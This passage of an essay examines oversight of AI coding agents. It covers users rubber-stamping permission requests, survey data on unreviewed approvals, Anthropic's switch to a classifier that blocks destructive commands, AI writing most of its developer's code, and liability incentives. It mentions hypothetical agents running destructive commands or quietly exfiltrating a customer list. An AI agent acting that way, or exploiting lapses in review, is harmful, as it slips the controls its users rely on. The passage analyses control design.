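The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer. Anthropic also benefits if customers let its agents run for longer. But its records of actual use support the same conclusion. Users approved 97% of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, describe the same problem at Cursor, a rival company, where people stop reading requests carefully after seeing enough of them.

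It can be reasonable to stop checking an agent's commands. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and reading each one properly takes a minute. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of the dangerous ones prevents one accident for every 7,350 minutes of reading, so the reading is worthwhile only if an average accident does more harm than losing about 123 hours of work. If the agent improves until only one command in 10,000 is dangerous, that threshold rises to 1,225 hours. People also become less attentive when they rarely find anything, so they catch a smaller share of the dangerous commands and checking becomes even less worthwhile.

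In August 2026 Anthropic replaced requests for user approval with the classifier as the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. The classifier allows ordinary actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. This is much safer on the experiment's figures, in which testers missed 86.4% of the dangerous commands and the classifier missed 11%. At those rates, an agent using the classifier would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands for more to get through than under human approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

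The change also moves the judging step of the control loop from a person to another AI system. That seems a good trade for shell commands in 2026. But when the system had to ask for approval, people who had stopped reading the requests could start again if they became suspicious. Once the system acts by default, somebody has to notice a problem without being asked to look.

### Careful reviewers who approve quickly

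Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They found that 64% often approved at least one type of action, such as running destructive commands or opening files that contain passwords, without close review. Among developers who carefully read most or all of the code an agent wrote, the figure was still 61%. A developer may read every line of the finished program and still miss that the agent sent a customer list somewhere while writing it, because that action does not appear in the code.

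Developers who gave their agents more autonomy did not compensate by checking requests more closely. Wu and colleagues compared autonomy on different kinds of work with approval of different kinds of action. In 48 of the 77 comparisons, developers who gave agents more autonomy also approved more actions without close review. Autonomy was not significantly associated with the use of other safeguards in any comparison. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after controlling for how much and how long people had used agents.

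In the survey, the kind of work explained about 2% of the variation in how much autonomy developers said they gave their agents, while differences between developers explained about 28%. How closely an agent is supervised seems to depend much more on who is using it than on whether it is writing documentation or handling security. The results therefore don't support the idea that people pay closer attention when more is at stake. However, the survey relied on self-reports and can't establish causes.

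People do exercise judgement when they are asked about something they can judge. Claude Code's users refused only 3% of individual permission requests, but they rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval. A plan is short, comes once, and describes something the user has an opinion about, while a command is one of hundreds and a single word may make it dangerous. This somewhat supports Gholinejad's proposal that people approve a few decisions instead of every change.

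### The predictions in 2026

Karnofsky's picture fitted the first general language models fairly well. GPT-3 and the original ChatGPT answered a question and waited for the next one, although their reasoning was harder to see than Karnofsky had expected. One reader in the 2023 discussion gave him credit for this but thought Gwern was ultimately proving right, because companies were turning the models into agents as fast as they could.

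This process is well advanced at Anthropic. According to the company's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of its code before Claude Code's first release in February 2025, and more than 80% of its merged code by May 2026. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* cites a figure of more than 90% of contributions for September, from the company's filing for its share offering. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the filing doesn't define a contribution or state how much of the code goes into use without human changes.

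According to the same filing, the daily volume of code per engineer is more than 45 times the 2024 average. An engineer who spent one hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024 would now need more than 45 hours a day to read the same share at the same speed. Engineers increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it, and The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Amdahl's law predicts this bottleneck, and also that the company will look for ways to reduce human review.

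Delegation is spreading from writing code to deciding what to try next. Anthropic compared Claude's choices with those of human researchers at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. These are single decisions, and choosing the next experiment well is much easier than running a research programme. But researchers who find Claude's suggestions reliable have the same reason to stop checking them as developers have to stop checking its commands.

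Competition adds to the pressure, as Gwern expected. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a business plan built on "closing the loop", in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. By his account, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't do this. In the filing, Anthropic also warns investors that using AI to build AI could be a considerable safety risk. A company can hold both views and still go ahead, because stopping alone would leave the work to others.

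Yudkowsky's claim that most software doesn't ask permission now describes coding agents better than it did a year ago. Armstrong's mechanism is harder to assess because people have been so willing to turn models into agents that nobody can tell whether the models' own advice would have led them to do it.

Programming may be unusually easy to delegate, however. Automatic tests catch many mistakes, and developers can usually restore an earlier version of a file. In Anthropic's study of early 2026, software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions that agents took through the company's public service, and no other field exceeded a few per cent. About 73% of all the actions appeared to involve a person in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude made these classifications from limited information. People were less often involved in complex tasks (67%) than in the simplest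 ones (87%), a worrying pattern if agents move into medicine or finance.

### Barak's forklift

The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts that people will build agents and that humans need not always be in the loop. He disagrees with Gwern about where the intelligence comes from. Barak thinks the most effective way to turn computing power into intelligence is hard to improve on: training a very large model to predict fixed data. He compares such a model to a forklift that does the heavy lifting. He estimates that the developers of a chatbot like GPT-3.5 spent 99.9% of the computing power on the predictor, and that only a light addition made it useful in conversation. On this view, tools and agents are specialised parts of one system rather than competitors.

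Barak's account fits the models of that time better than it fits the newest ones. Kaplan's figures show that reinforcement learning made OpenAI's models much more capable with almost no change in how well they predict text. Gwern had expected this kind of training to matter. But the models still get most of their knowledge from learning to predict text, so Barak has a good reply to the claim that only an agent can become very intelligent.

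Barak's division is less reassuring about control. If nearly all of the cost goes into a predictor that takes no actions, anyone who has the predictor can make an agent for a small fraction of that cost. A company might train a highly capable tool and publish its weights, and others might build a dozen agents on it within a week. The division would help most if the owner kept the predictor private and decided what could be connected to it.

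### Changing the incentives

Gwern concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the move to agents, though he expects the pressure to remain. How much they slow it depends on who bears the losses from accidents. Suppose a dangerous command would lose a software company 50 hours of work and its customers another 5,000. In the earlier example, a minute of checking was worthwhile only if an accident would lose more than 123 hours. The company would therefore skip the check if it ignored its customers' losses, but not if it had to compensate them. Aguirre's proposal for strict liability would require that compensation.

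Liability gives companies a reason to use whatever best prevents harm, which may not be a person. A liable company would do better to buy a classifier that catches 89% of dangerous commands than to pay somebody who catches 13.6%. A law that makes companies pay for damage could therefore lead them, sensibly, to remove human approval sooner from every task where a machine is the better judge. Legislators who want people to keep a say for other reasons, such as the right to decide which risks patients take, would have to require human approval separately, and require it at a point where people actually refuse things.

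Buyers have some influence too. When Anthropic changed its default, it left the new mode optional for enterprise customers so that their administrators could review it first. Administrators can also switch it off for a whole organisation. A hospital or a government department could go further by specifying in its contracts which actions always need a named person's consent. That would give suppliers a reason to build systems that work well under such limits. Many users would welcome these limits. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them grant more autonomy, in more than half of the answers the developers wanted agents that are bounded, observable or reversible.

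*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) suggests a compromise in which platforms restrict an agent's freedom on high-risk tasks, such as changes to login systems, and leave it more independence for routine work. Nobody yet knows how much this would reduce productivity, or whether developers would find ways around it. The platform would probably have to enforce the limits itself. For six of the seven types of action in the survey, developers of safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, gave approval without close review more often than other developers did.
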